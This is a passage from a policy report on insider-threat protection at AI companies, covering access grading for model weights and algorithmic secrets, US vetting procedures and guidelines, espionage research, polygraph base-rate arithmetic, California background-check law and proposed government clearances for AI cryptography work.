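Broad access also raises the risk of theft. Suppose that each person who can copy the weights has a one in 1,000 chance of trying to steal them in a given year, independently of everyone else. With *n* such people, the chance of at least one attempt is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is about 3 percent for 30 people and 35 percent for 430, the number who could copy the weights if the researchers kept their access. Vetting would have to keep out 93 percent of the would-be thieves to reduce the larger group's risk to that of the smaller one. Martin and Mercer call the evidence for vetting limited, and it gives no reason to expect vetting to work that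 well.

The calculation makes small groups look safer than they are. If only 30 people can reach the weights, a foreign intelligence service will concentrate on those 30, and each will face more pressure than a member of a larger group would. A company that cuts access still has to vet the people who keep it, but it can vet them more thoroughly because there are fewer of them.

### Where grading goes wrong

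Managers have an incentive to grade posts too high, because they may take the blame for a theft if they grade a post too low, while grading it too high only adds to the security department's workload. If every post in the invented company moved to the top level, investigators would spend most of their 240,000 hours on people who can't reach anything valuable, and would probably rush the checks on those who can.

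The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues could push a company in this direction. It places every access point to the secure network, where staff develop and train models, inside guarded "Red Zones" that only people with SenL-5 approval may enter without an escort. Taken literally, this would require the invented company's 400 researchers to have either SenL-5 approval or a constant escort to work on that network, even if none of them could copy the weights. Approving them all would make the top level as large as if the company had never restricted access.

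One remedy is to make managers name the permission that justifies a high grade, and to lower the grade when that permission ends. Reviewers would then have something definite to check each year.

A company that grades only its own employees will miss people who have access to the same systems but work for someone else. OpenAI said in October 2023 that it did not distribute the weights of its unreleased models outside the company and its technology partner Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. A full list of sensitive jobs would therefore have had to include any at Microsoft that gave access to those weights. The company also needs to grade gig workers who fine-tune models.

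If 20 technicians at the invented company's cloud provider can copy the weights, the number of people with that power rises from 30 to 50, while the staff list stays at 4,000. Encryption that prevents the technicians from reading the weights would remove most of them from the count. Thiergart and colleagues would assign sensitivity levels to outside developers and require escorts for vendors in Red Zones. OpenAI's framework mentions screening for contractors as well as employees. RAND goes further at its fourth security level and calls for vetting investors and others with influence, who may never touch a company system but can put pressure on those who do.

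Algorithmic secrets are the hardest to grade because so many people need them. If the company puts everyone who knows an important method in the top level, that level will include most researchers. But leaving them in the middle level entrusts some of the company's most valuable knowledge to people who have had only a moderate check.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) drew on 20 specialists to extend RAND's work on weights to training methods and similar know-how. Its main proposal is to divide the knowledge into compartments, so that fewer people hold all of it. Suppose 300 of the invented company's researchers work on a new training method. Moving them all to the top level would raise the number of people there from 100 to 400. If the company arranges the work so that only 20 of them know the complete method, it can move only those 20. It also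 has to apply the same limits to its AI tools, since a coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may reveal one team's methods to another.

A company may also decide to protect its methods less strictly than its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider this reasonable if the company judges that attackers are more likely to target the weights. Their two highest levels of protection for methods would require vetting to government standards and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication, and would change how the whole organisation works.

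Compartments work best for methods with many parts, but some of the most valuable ideas are too small to divide. The specialists gave the example of the attention mechanism, the core of the design behind modern language models, which someone could have revealed in an overheard phone call. A company can either confine such an idea to a handful of deeply vetted people, who must then do all the work that depends on it, or accept the risk of sharing it with researchers at the middle level.

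## Checking whether a person can be trusted

Once a company knows how much damage someone in a particular job could do, it has to decide whom to trust with that job. The US government has the best-documented procedure for this, and the main proposals for AI companies borrow from it. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a RAND guide for applicants by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, divides the procedure into as many as six steps, from a conditional job offer to automated checks that continue for as long as the person stays. People in low-risk jobs skip some of the steps.

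### From the job offer to the decision

Vetting has to start with identity, because a clean record may belong to someone else, as KnowBe4 discovered when it hired a North Korean worker. Federal agencies take fingerprints for many posts, both to confirm identity and to search criminal records, and the background investigation cannot start until the prints arrive. Fingerprints expose an impostor only if a database already holds the prints of the impostor or of the person being impersonated. A company that hires remotely could add a simpler test by having applicants bring their original documents to an office and later confirming that the same person is doing the job.

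The applicant also fills in a questionnaire about matters such as past addresses and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. More sensitive posts require more detail. The government expects applicants to answer in their own words, without relying on AI tools, according to Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues' *Frequently Asked Questions and Common Misperceptions* (2026). The form also tests honesty, because investigators compare the answers with records and with what other people tell them.

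The agency then runs quick checks on credit, citizenship and identity, and searches federal financial and law enforcement databases. If these reveal nothing alarming, some agencies let the applicant start work on an interim clearance, which the agency can withdraw at any time. This fills the post sooner, but the newcomer may see sensitive material before anyone has spoken to the person's references. An AI company could reduce that risk by starting a new researcher on less sensitive work.

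In the full investigation, an investigator verifies the answers, gathers more records and, for the more sensitive posts, interviews the applicant, referees and other contacts. Interviews are most useful where the paper record has a gap. If a form shows eight months without a job, the investigator can ask the applicant what happened and then ask a former flatmate the same question. An adjudicator at the agency, not the investigator, reads the completed file and decides whether the applicant passes. Some intelligence and law enforcement agencies also require a polygraph, a medical examination or a psychological assessment.

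Approved staff go into continuous vetting. The government used to reinvestigate people in sensitive posts only every five to ten years, so an arrest or a sudden debt could go unnoticed for years. Automated checks now cover seven categories: terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, crime, credit, public records and matters specific to the agency. Staff also update their questionnaire every five years and must report certain changes themselves. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Policy Guidance* lists the separate directives that govern these reporting duties, polygraphs and the use of public social media posts. Continuous vetting works well for events that leave a record, but no database will show that a foreign intelligence officer has befriended an engineer at a conference.

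### The thirteen guidelines

Every federal adjudicator who decides on a clearance or a sensitive post uses the same criteria, the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017). The Director of National Intelligence issued them as the government's Security Executive Agent, and officials usually call them SEAD 4 (Security Executive Agent Directive 4).

| Guideline | Main concern |
|---|---|
| A. Allegiance to the United States | Support for acts against the country, or putting another country's interests first |
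| B. Foreign influence | Relatives, contacts, business or property abroad that could divide loyalties or expose the person to pressure |
| C. Foreign preference | Conduct that favours another country, such as seeking a post in its government |
| D. Sexual behaviour | Criminal or reckless behaviour, or behaviour that invites blackmail |
| E. Personal conduct | Dishonesty and rule-breaking, especially lying during vetting |
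| F. Financial considerations | Unpaid debts, gambling problems or unexplained wealth |
| G. Alcohol consumption | Drinking that impairs judgement |
| H. Drug involvement and substance misuse | Illegal drugs and misuse of prescription drugs |
| I. Psychological conditions | Conditions that impair judgement or reliability (counselling alone does not count against anyone) |
| J. Criminal conduct | Crimes, even without a charge or conviction |
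| K. Handling protected information | Mishandling government secrets or an employer's confidential information |
| L. Outside activities | Other work, paid or unpaid, that conflicts with security duties |
| M. Use of information technology | Unauthorised access, copying or changes to computer systems |

For each guideline, SEAD 4 explains the concern and lists facts that could count against a person and facts that could outweigh them. For example, an applicant who can't pay a debt raises a concern under Guideline F, but the adjudicator can set that concern aside if the debt came from an illness or a lost job and the applicant has dealt with it responsibly. Few facts lead to automatic refusal, but current illegal drug use does, and no agency head can waive it.

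Adjudicators must judge the "whole person", using all the reliable information they have, good and bad, past and present, to decide whether someone is an acceptable security risk. They weigh bad conduct using nine factors, including how serious and recent it was, the person's age at the time, their motive, whether it could expose them to pressure and whether it is likely to happen again. A theft at 17 counts for less than the same theft at 35. This approach can also work against an applicant, because several small matters may add up to a pattern of poor judgement even if none would justify refusal alone.

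SEAD 4 also requires adjudicators to resolve any doubt in favour of national security, so an applicant with a mixed record has to remove the doubt without the adjudicator having to prove the applicant is dangerous. The directive states that there is "no positive test for allegiance". Adjudicators can look for signs of disloyalty, but finding none doesn't prove someone is loyal.

### An AI researcher with family abroad

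Suppose an AI company has adopted these guidelines, and Anna Zhou, a fictional 36-year-old researcher, applies for a post with direct access to its model weights. She moved from China to the United States at 19, is now an American citizen and lives in California with her husband and two children. She phones her mother and brother in Nanjing every week. Her mother is a retired teacher, and her brother is an engineer at a state-owned telecoms company. Zhou holds $6 million of the AI company's shares and sold another $2 million of them last year. She also gives unpaid advice to a friend's start-up in Singapore. She left that role off her questionnaire but reported it unprompted before her interview.

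Zhou's money is the easiest part to check. A sudden rise in wealth raises a concern under Guideline F because a foreign state might have paid for it, but a legal source of income resolves that concern. Zhou's share statements and tax returns account for all of her new wealth. This rules out a secret payment, but it does not show that she would never steal. Xuechen Li was also newly rich when, xAI alleges, he copied its files.

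The start-up comes under Guideline L, which covers unpaid work for foreign organisations. Zhou can resolve the concern by giving up the role, or the security office can examine it and decide there is no conflict. Her omission is potentially more serious, since deliberate concealment is a concern under Guideline E and may be enough to have an application denied. If she corrects it promptly and in good faith, before anyone confronts her, that would count strongly in her favour.

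Her family is the hardest part. Under Guideline B, relatives abroad are a concern only if they raise the risk of pressure or divided loyalty, and the adjudicator must consider whether the country is known to target Americans for their secrets. Casual and infrequent contact would reduce the concern, but Zhou phones every week. Her mother has no official position, but her brother works for the state, which could threaten his job or use him to pass on a request. Her husband, her children and her 17 years in America count in her favour. Such ties can outweigh the concern if they are deep enough for the adjudicator to expect her to put American interests first. The adjudicator has to predict, without any record that shows it, what she would do if a security officer visited her mother.

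SEAD 4 lets the adjudicator approve Zhou, refuse her, or approve her with conditions if extra measures can reduce a concern but not remove it. The company might require her to leave the start-up, report any unusual approach made to her family and access the weights only with a colleague. Conditional approval seems best here because it limits what she could do alone if someone pressured her. But another adjudicator could read the same file, still have a doubt and refuse her without breaking any rule. Walsh and colleagues acknowledge that one federal agency may accept a risk that another rejects.

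### What studies of convicted spies found

The Defense Department founded the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center in 1986, after the arrest of John Walker, a Navy radioman who had spied for 20 years. The centre has since used public sources to build a database of Americans who betrayed secrets. The database is the best evidence available on whether vetting finds such people, though it covers mostly government secrets and includes only people who were caught.

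*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 people who committed espionage or related offences. When they began, 138 of them, about two in three, held a security clearance and so had already passed vetting. Another 62 had no clearance, and the status of the other nine is unknown. These figures show that a clearance is no guarantee, but not that vetting is useless. People without clearances rarely have secrets to sell, so most spies would hold a clearance even if vetting had turned away many other would-be spies. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) identifies at least six people who went through screening while they were spying and kept their clearances.

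The share without a clearance rose from 18 percent of those who began before 1980 to 43 percent of those who began in 1990 or later, partly because the later cases include more export violations and thefts of trade secrets, which don't require access to classified material. A third of the 62 relied on an accomplice who did have access. Gwendolyn Myers, for instance, spied for Cuba for decades with her husband, who worked at the State Department. Vetting only the employee can miss someone at home who encourages the crime.

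Few of these people seem to have taken a job in order to steal. In *The Resource Exfiltration Project*, Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues (2019) examined 83 people convicted of taking material from the Defense Department, some of whom also appear in Herbig's study. Only nine had sought or kept a particular job in order to take material. The researchers found no evidence of such a plan for the other 74, though this does not prove there was none. The result agrees with Martin and Mercer's account of insiders in general. Herbig and Wiskoff also found that very few applicants intend to spy, and concluded that agencies should put more effort into reassessing people who already have access.

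Herbig also identified each person's strongest motive, which was sometimes the only one.

| Strongest motive | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Divided loyalties | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Disgruntlement | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| Coercion | 7% | 0% | 0% |

The researchers had to infer these motives from press reports and court records, and spies often give flattering explanations after their arrest. Even so, divided loyalties, meaning a commitment to another country or cause, have grown enough as a motive to matter. Most spies also earned little. Among those who began in 1990 or later and whose payment is known, 68 percent received nothing, often because investigators caught them before they delivered anything.

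Those who wanted money were not necessarily in debt. Money was a motive for 40 of the 83 people Jaros and colleagues studied, but only 21 of the 83 had shown any behaviour that would raise a financial concern under Guideline F. The researchers concluded that the usual cause was greed. A credit check would have found nothing wrong with most of these people, and would be even less useful at an AI company whose staff have become rich from shares.

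Alcohol and drug concerns were rarer still, with 12 people each. All 83 had broken the rules on handling information, but this doesn't help predict theft, because in most cases the breach was the theft itself or part of it. Herbig and Wiskoff found that 80 percent of the 150 spies they studied had shown at least one concern from the guidelines. They also warned that such concerns are so common among cleared staff, and spies so rare, that the guidelines alone cannot predict espionage.

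The evidence gives some support for asking about foreign ties like Zhou's. In Herbig and Wiskoff's study, foreign intelligence services had recruited two-fifths of the spies with relatives or other close connections abroad, compared with 6 percent of the rest. But these figures cover only people who became spies, so they don't measure how many people with family abroad ever spy, which is what Zhou's adjudicator would need to know.

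People often decided to spy after an event that happened too late to appear on their application form. Heuer argues in *The Insider Espionage Threat*, an older government training essay, that a betrayal requires an opportunity, a motive, weakened inhibitions and a trigger that pushes the person to act. He found that about three-quarters of the cleared Americans arrested over the previous 20 years had volunteered to spy or had joined a close friend who had. A quarter of the spies Herbig and Wiskoff studied had gone through a personal crisis, such as a divorce, in the months before their first attempt. For 20 of the people in Jaros and colleagues' study, a setback at work contributed to the decision.

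### Polygraphs and rare spies

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily signs while an examiner asks questions. The examiner infers from changes in these signs whether the person is lying. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence for using polygraphs to screen employees, particularly at the Energy Department's laboratories.

The committee estimated the polygraph's accuracy from 57 studies, mostly of mock crimes. Examiners in these studies could tell lies from truth at rates well above chance but well below perfection. All 57 studies concerned specific incidents, which allow clear questions such as "Did you take the file home yesterday?" Screening questions are vaguer. An honest engineer asked whether they have ever revealed secrets to an unauthorised person may remember a careless remark at dinner and react as a liar would. A trained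 spy may be able to control the signs the machine records. Only one study had tested the polygraph on real job applicants, and it was flawed.

The committee then worked out what would happen if an agency tested 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which means a random liar would score as more suspicious than a random truth-teller nine times in ten. The committee thought this was better than real screening could achieve.

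| How the examiners set the test | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| To accuse few loyal employees | 2 | 39 | 8 |

The National Research Council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on it in screening employees. The main difficulty is that spies are so rare. One of the council's examples is a test that catches half of all liars. If half of the people tested are guilty, about 81 percent of those it flags are guilty, but if only one in 1,000 is guilty, that share falls to about 0.4 percent. The council stressed that any check of similar accuracy has the same problem. It advised agencies that still used the polygraph for screening to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further.

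The Energy Department later began to require a specific cause for each polygraph test. This cut the number of employees covered from an estimated 20,000 or more to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

### Four insiders among 4,000 staff

The same arithmetic applies to an AI company. Suppose four of the invented company's 4,000 staff are hostile insiders, and a vetting check catches 80 percent of hostile insiders but wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. On average, it will flag 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 insiders and 0.05 × 3,996, or about 200, innocent people, so only about one in 63 of the people flagged will be a hostile insider.

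Now suppose the company applies the check only to its 100 most sensitive posts, and one of the four insiders holds such a post. The check has an 80 percent chance of finding that person and flags about five innocent people. About one flag in seven is correct, and a small security team can investigate six people thoroughly.

The share of flags that are right is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of people checked who are hostile insiders, *s* is the share of those insiders that the check catches, and *f* is the share of innocent people it flags. All three numbers in the example are assumptions. The next table changes them one at a time for the company-wide check.

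| Assumption | Insiders found | Innocent people flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3.2 | 200 | 1 in 63 |
| 40 insiders instead of 4 | 32 | 198 | 1 in 7 |
| Check catches 40 percent, not 80 | 1.6 | 200 | 1 in 126 |
| Check wrongly flags 1 percent, not 5 | 3.2 | 40 | 1 in 13 |

Nobody knows how many hostile insiders work at AI companies, and this uncertainty has the largest effect on how often a check's flags are correct. The National Research Council's example used a rate of one in 1,000. If the true rate is one in 10,000, one in 600 flags from a company-wide check would be correct.

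The example for the top posts also assumes that insiders are more common where the valuable material is. Its rate of one in 100 is ten times the rate for the whole company. This is plausible, because foreign states try to recruit people with access and insiders tend to seek more access. But if insiders were spread evenly, a flag in a top post would be no more reliable than a flag anywhere else. Checking only those posts would still help the company, because it would have five innocent people to clear instead of 200 and would be protecting its most valuable systems.

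A company can also check everyone lightly and look more closely only at those it flags. If the follow-up check has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, the 203 flags fall to about 13, of which roughly one in five is an insider. But the company then finds, on average, only 2.6 of the four insiders. Independent mistakes are also hard to achieve, because two checks that draw on credit records will tend to flag the same honest person for the same old debt.

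The example probably overstates how well checks at hiring work, since it assumes that insiders are already hostile when the company vets them. In Jaros and colleagues' study, only nine of the 83 people, or 11 percent, had planned to steal when they sought or kept their jobs. If the same were true of AI companies, a hiring check that caught 80 percent of such people would stop only about 9 percent of eventual thieves. The true figure may be higher, because the study could not include planted agents whom vetting had already turned away. The calculation also treats a flag as a yes or no, whereas an adjudicator can ask questions, impose conditions or clear the person.

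### AI in background checks

Much of an investigator's work is finding records and comparing them with a form, which AI can do quickly. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency carries out most federal background investigations. In June 2026 one of its officials, Mark Nehmer, said that AI could cut parts of the process from "months to hours". According to Defense One's *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, the agency wants AI to make many very small decisions and then give a package of evidence to a senior analyst, who reaches the conclusion. Nehmer expected a change in defence purchasing rules to bring the agency about 43,000 clearance requests a year.

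The claim covers only parts of the process, and the agency may still wait weeks for a referee to answer. Nehmer did not name the AI systems or give an error rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the faster checks are as accurate as the old ones. An AI system could attach another person's criminal record to an applicant with the same name, or leave an overseas company out of its summary because the name was spelled differently. The applicant may notice the false record and challenge it, but nobody is likely to notice the missing company.

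Leaving the decision to a human helps only if that person can find such mistakes. Martin and Mercer point out that language models tend to present right and wrong answers with equal confidence, and that people may trust a model too much because it is usually right. An analyst who has read 500 accurate summaries has little reason to open the original records for the next one. An agency could test for this by planting errors in some files and counting how many the analysts catch.

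When checks are fast, an organisation may also be tempted to check more people more often, and even a small error rate will then produce many false alarms. If an automated check wrongly flags one innocent employee in 1,000 each month, a company with 4,000 staff will have about 48 false alarms a year. The company can manage that if each takes an hour to clear, but not if each suspends an engineer's access for a month.

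### Debt, drugs and disloyalty

Critics can fairly object that vetting is meant to find disloyalty but instead finds debt and drug use. Debts and drug tests leave records, whereas a decision to help a foreign state may leave none until the person acts on it. Studies of convicted spies support this objection. Most of the people Jaros and colleagues studied had shown no sign of financial trouble, and only about one in seven had shown a drug problem. A company that followed the guidelines mechanically could reject a gifted researcher for recent drug use and hire a thief who has no debts and doesn't use drugs.

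The guidelines are meant to find unreliable people as well as disloyal ones. Someone who drinks heavily may leave a laptop in a taxi, and careless employees cause losses too. Someone with a secret gambling debt may be open to blackmail, but this argument has less support than its long use in vetting suggests. Herbig found no case after 1979 in which coercion was the strongest motive. That may be because vetting kept out the people who were easiest to blackmail, or because blackmail is an uncommon way to recruit Americans, and the data can't distinguish between the two.

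Defenders of vetting also argue that it deters people it would never detect. Someone with a false identity or a hidden employer may not apply to a company that takes fingerprints and interviews referees. Heuer lists fear of being caught among the main things that stop employees from betraying secrets. Despite its verdict on accuracy, the National Research Council accepted that polygraph screening probably deters some violations, discourages some risky applicants and leads others to confess. Spies who were deterred from applying cannot be counted, and the Council based its view on agency reports and indirect evidence.

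This benefit depends on people believing that the test works, whether or not it does. The committee warned that officials may also believe it works and relax other precautions. Screening can also put off honest people who fear a false result.

Deterrence supports repeated checks more strongly than a single deep check at hiring. If an employee first thinks in her fourth year of selling a training method, the interview she passed before joining will not deter her, but expecting another one next spring might.

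## Who does the vetting, the employer or the state

Either the AI company or a government agency could employ the adjudicator who decides whether Anna Zhou may work with model weights. A company adjudicator knows the job and can decide within days, but cannot see what intelligence services know about Zhou or her brother. A government adjudicator may see those files but has to follow rules written for people who handle state secrets. In a third arrangement, the company decides and the government supplies information or advice.

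### The company decides alone

American AI companies vet most of their staff themselves, which has several advantages. The company knows best what each permission lets an engineer do. It can approve someone with conditions and withdraw access the next day if something looks wrong. It can hire citizens of Canada or India, whom the government would normally refuse a clearance. Company vetting also keeps officials out of private hiring. An agency with a veto over who works at an AI company could use it against a researcher who had criticised the government, and secrecy would make the abuse hard to prove.

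American law lets private employers ask job candidates much, but not all, of what the government asks, and some questions have to wait until after a job offer. The main rules for a company in California come from federal laws on civil rights, disability and polygraphs, and from the state's own employment laws.

| Subject | What the company may do |
|---|---|
| Past jobs, education and referees | Ask and verify, but not ask about past pay |
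| Criminal record | Ask after a conditional offer, then weigh the offence against the duties of the job |
| Credit record | Obtain a report only for certain jobs, including those with access to trade secrets |
| Health | Ask only after a conditional offer, and ask everyone entering the same kind of job |
| Drugs | Test for current illegal use, but generally not ask about past cannabis use |
| Social media | Read public posts, but not demand passwords |
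| Polygraph | Not request one from an applicant, with narrow exceptions |
| Ties abroad | Ask about outside jobs and business interests, but not reject someone for their national origin |

A company that copied the government's long questionnaire word for word could easily break the rules on health and cannabis. California exempts jobs that require a federal clearance or background investigation from its cannabis rules, but most jobs at AI companies require neither.

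The Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) is the state law that matters most for deeper checks. It applies when an employer pays an outside firm to report on someone's character, reputation or way of life. The employer must first tell the person in writing what the inquiry will cover and then get their written authorisation. If the person asks for a copy of the report, the employer must send it within three business days of receiving the report. An employer that breaks these rules can owe the person $10,000 or more.

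Suppose Zhou's prospective employer hires former intelligence officers to find out whether her brother's company works with China's security services. Zhou has to agree to the inquiry, and she can read the report. If the investigators have confused her brother with another man of the same name, she can correct them. But if a foreign service has recruited her, the report would show that service what the investigators had found and missed.

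In *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, Lyons (2026) argues that ICRAA in effect prevents companies from checking employees for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared" with a candidate. He wants Congress to override the state law and give technology companies federal authority to run these checks. He would also require counterintelligence assessments and foreign-influence checks for every federal contractor and grant recipient.

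"Prevents" is too strong, because ICRAA does not forbid questions about foreign ties and mainly governs reports bought from outsiders. A company whose own staff do the research has fewer duties, though it must still give the candidate copies of certain public records, such as convictions and court judgments, unless the candidate waives that right. The disclosure and consent rules also do not apply once an employer is investigating suspected misconduct. Lyons is right that a candidate with something to hide can learn from the report, but the right to a copy also lets an honest candidate find mistakes in it.

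Khawam and Schnabel, writing in Just Security, propose a narrower override. Congress would set aside only the procedural requirements that get in the way, and only for defined sensitive AI jobs. At the invented company with 4,000 staff, the override might cover the 100 people in the top level, or 600 if it included the middle level. Lyons's proposal has no such limit, so a technology company could use it for a salesperson. The narrow version gives up much less, because only the people whose dishonesty could do the most damage lose the right to see their reports.

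Even without ICRAA, a company would lack information it needs for vetting. Lyons points out that a technology company has no way to know whether a new employee is drawing a second salary from a programme tied to the Chinese military. A private employer also can't normally search the FBI's fingerprint records unless a statute allows it. Lyons proposes that organisations with material backing from a country of concern declare it in a public register. He would also let the government designate talent programmes and make it a crime to knowingly accept money from them, which would give companies clear grounds to dismiss someone who did. He also proposes a tax credit to help with the cost of counter-espionage programmes.

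### The company decides with government help

The government could help fill the biggest gap in company vetting while leaving the hiring decision to the company. With the candidate's consent, the company would send a name, date of birth and passport number to an agency. The agency would search its files and reply that it had found nothing, that it had a concern, or that the company should restrict the person's access. The company could still hire a foreign citizen and set its own conditions. It would also have some chance of spotting an applicant whom a counterintelligence service had been watching for years.

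Such a search is useful mainly when it finds something. As an invented example, suppose one applicant in 1,000 is a foreign agent and the agency has records on one in five of those agents. If it finds nothing on an applicant, the chance that the applicant is an agent falls only from one in 1,000 to about one in 1,250. The company would therefore be wrong to treat a search that finds nothing as proof of loyalty, or to relax its other controls because of it.

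Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government keep the sensitive findings and send the company only a recommendation about access. This would reduce the conflict with ICRAA, because the company would not hold the findings. But the company could not judge the evidence, and the candidate could not respond to it. Zhou might lose the job because an agency had confused her brother with someone else, a mistake she could have corrected had it appeared in a private report.

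A company that follows such advice may also face a discrimination claim. The Civil Rights Act lets an employer turn away someone who fails to meet a national security requirement that a statute or executive order imposes on the job, but a voluntary recommendation may not count as a requirement. If an engineer sued, the company might have to defend its decision without ever having seen the reasons for it. A workable scheme would therefore need a legal basis for the recommendation and a way to contest it, perhaps before a reviewer who can read the secret file.

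President Trump opened the way for this kind of help on 5 June 2026. Section 4(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's director 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced AI. The partnerships "may include" threat intelligence, joint testing of systems for weaknesses, better security for data centres, and help with personnel vetting. The agencies must seek partnerships, but no partnership has to cover vetting and no company has to join one. The memorandum creates no right that a company or an employee could enforce in court.

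The 120 days ended on 3 October, and public signs of progress on vetting are scarce. The memorandum gave a role to the NSA's AI Security Center, which the agency has since renamed. The centre's public page, *Super Intelligence Security Center*, invites companies to work with the centre on weaknesses in AI systems and on good practice. It defines its subject as protecting data, models and their development from digital attack, theft and damage, and doesn't mention checks on people. The NSA's statement of 8 December, as Lotz quotes it, doesn't mention vetting either. An agency could be helping a company in secret, but Feith was still calling for help with vetting in December, which suggests that the memorandum had not settled the matter.

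The draft Security Level 5 standard offers companies two ways to vet the people closest to the model weights. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* describes the first as a formal partnership in which the government investigates and adjudicates under its existing powers. The task force expects this to give the strongest assurance, but it requires the government's participation and perhaps new legal authority. The second is the task force's own scheme of sensitivity levels, which a company can run without the government, though it would work much better with government information. Either way, extra controls are needed for anyone who starts work before their vetting is complete.

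The task force has not decided whether the company-run path is good enough. Its *Open Questions* include whether private vetting can ever be sufficient at that level, or whether companies will need classified contracts, shared intelligence or a new law. Even a more expensive background check won't help a company if the relevant facts are in a government file. The task force also leaves open what would count as equivalent screening for staff in overseas offices, and how far California and Illinois privacy law would let companies monitor people. It wants companies to adopt the standard, so its doubts deserve some weight.

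### The government clears people

Government clearance has its own advantages. Investigators can use official records, adjudicators apply one set of guidelines, and lying on the federal form is a crime. Researchers can also take a clearance from one company to another. When companies vet alone, an applicant rejected by one can apply to a rival that doesn't know about the rejection. People who are refused clearance can usually challenge the decision formally, an option few private employers offer.

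But an AI company cannot simply ask the government to clear its staff. It has to sponsor each person and hold a facility clearance of its own. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company for that clearance, normally because a contract requires access to classified material. Officials then examine the company's ownership for foreign influence and clear its key managers. Executive Order 12968, which set the basic rules in 1995, requires agencies to limit clearances to people who need classified information and to keep their number to a minimum. It also reserves clearances for American citizens, with narrow exceptions for limited access.

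Clearances are tied to classified work because they let the government decide who sees its own secrets. Under the executive order on classification, officials may classify information only if the government owns it, produced it or controls it. An AI company owns its weights, but a contract can bring part of its work under that rule. Without such a contract, the government would need another source of authority, such as an Act of Congress, before it could require clearances for ordinary commercial research.

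The wait is a bigger obstacle than the price. In 2024 and 2025 a typical Top Secret case took around eight months from start to finish, and a Secret case roughly half as long. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency charged other agencies more than $5,000 for a Top Secret investigation and a few hundred dollars for a Secret one. The Pentagon pays for investigations of its own contractors' employees. AI may since have shortened parts of the process, but Defense One reports that the wider effort to modernise federal vetting has repeatedly run late and over budget.

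If a researcher's work is worth $1 million a year to a company, eight months in which they can do nothing useful would cost it about $670,000, more than 100 times the price of the investigation. An interim clearance or less sensitive work would reduce that loss, but the company could still develop and replace a model before a new hire is allowed to work on it.

If the government refuses a clearance to a defence contractor's employee, the employee can ask for the reasons, see the unclassified evidence and request a hearing before an administrative judge, whose decision can be appealed to a board. Courts rarely help, because the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to a clearance and that judges should generally leave the merits to the executive. Even so, the hearing gives the employee more opportunity to contest a refusal than a secret recommendation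 would.

### Clearances for cryptography research

On 6 December 2026 Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people, that the NSA might require clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies. According to the story, which Geo News carried as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), the agency was also considering limits on commercial users' searches for weaknesses in encryption, and a rule giving the NSA the first look at significant code-breaking results.

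The sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the NSA's request. Google's work had nearly stopped in November, and Anthropic's had been on hold since October. The NSA had shown its proposals to the companies, but Reuters could not establish whether they would become formal rules, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them. The Commerce Department, not the NSA, has traditionally controlled the spread of American cryptographic technology.

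The case for a clearance rule is stronger for code-breaking research than for AI research in general. A method for breaking widely used encryption could expose government and financial secrets as soon as another state learned it. Few people need to know such a method, and the NSA employs people who can judge its importance. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) cites an Axios report that the companies had told the agency they could plausibly break encryption. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how companies conduct it and who sees the results.

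Critics doubt that the rule would keep the knowledge out of foreign hands. The cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign AI companies would do the research Americans could not, and that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that leading companies and independent experts also think research controls would harm national security. Defenders need to find weaknesses too, since organisations can't replace a broken algorithm until somebody knows it is broken.

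The pause had also set Anthropic back nearly two months already, according to one of Reuters' sources, who noted estimates that put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The companies paused only their cryptography research, so the overall American lead would not have shrunk by the full two months. But in cryptography, a competitor that kept working would have gained most of the time it needed to catch up.

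The clearance rule would affect foreign staff most. American AI companies, which employ experts from many countries, would have to seek exemptions or reserve key research for Americans. One source described the possibility that officials would classify a foreign cryptographer's work and then bar the cryptographer from reading it. Losing its foreign cryptographers might make a company more secure against spies but less able to understand the weakness its model had found.

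The NSA disputes part of this account. In a statement quoted by The Straits Times, the agency said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", but it didn't deny that it was considering clearances, and it gave no legal basis for requiring them.

Security clearances have rarely restricted theoretical science. After a dispute over cryptography in the late 1970s, a group of university and government representatives recommended, as a compromise, that cryptographers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publishing them. In the 1990s the government tried to control the use and export of strong encryption and largely gave up. Voluntary review might suit AI discoveries better than clearances would, because the NSA could learn about a dangerous result early without having to approve everyone who might produce one. But it would do little against an insider at the company,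 who would know the result before the NSA did.

### Where the state already screens private staff

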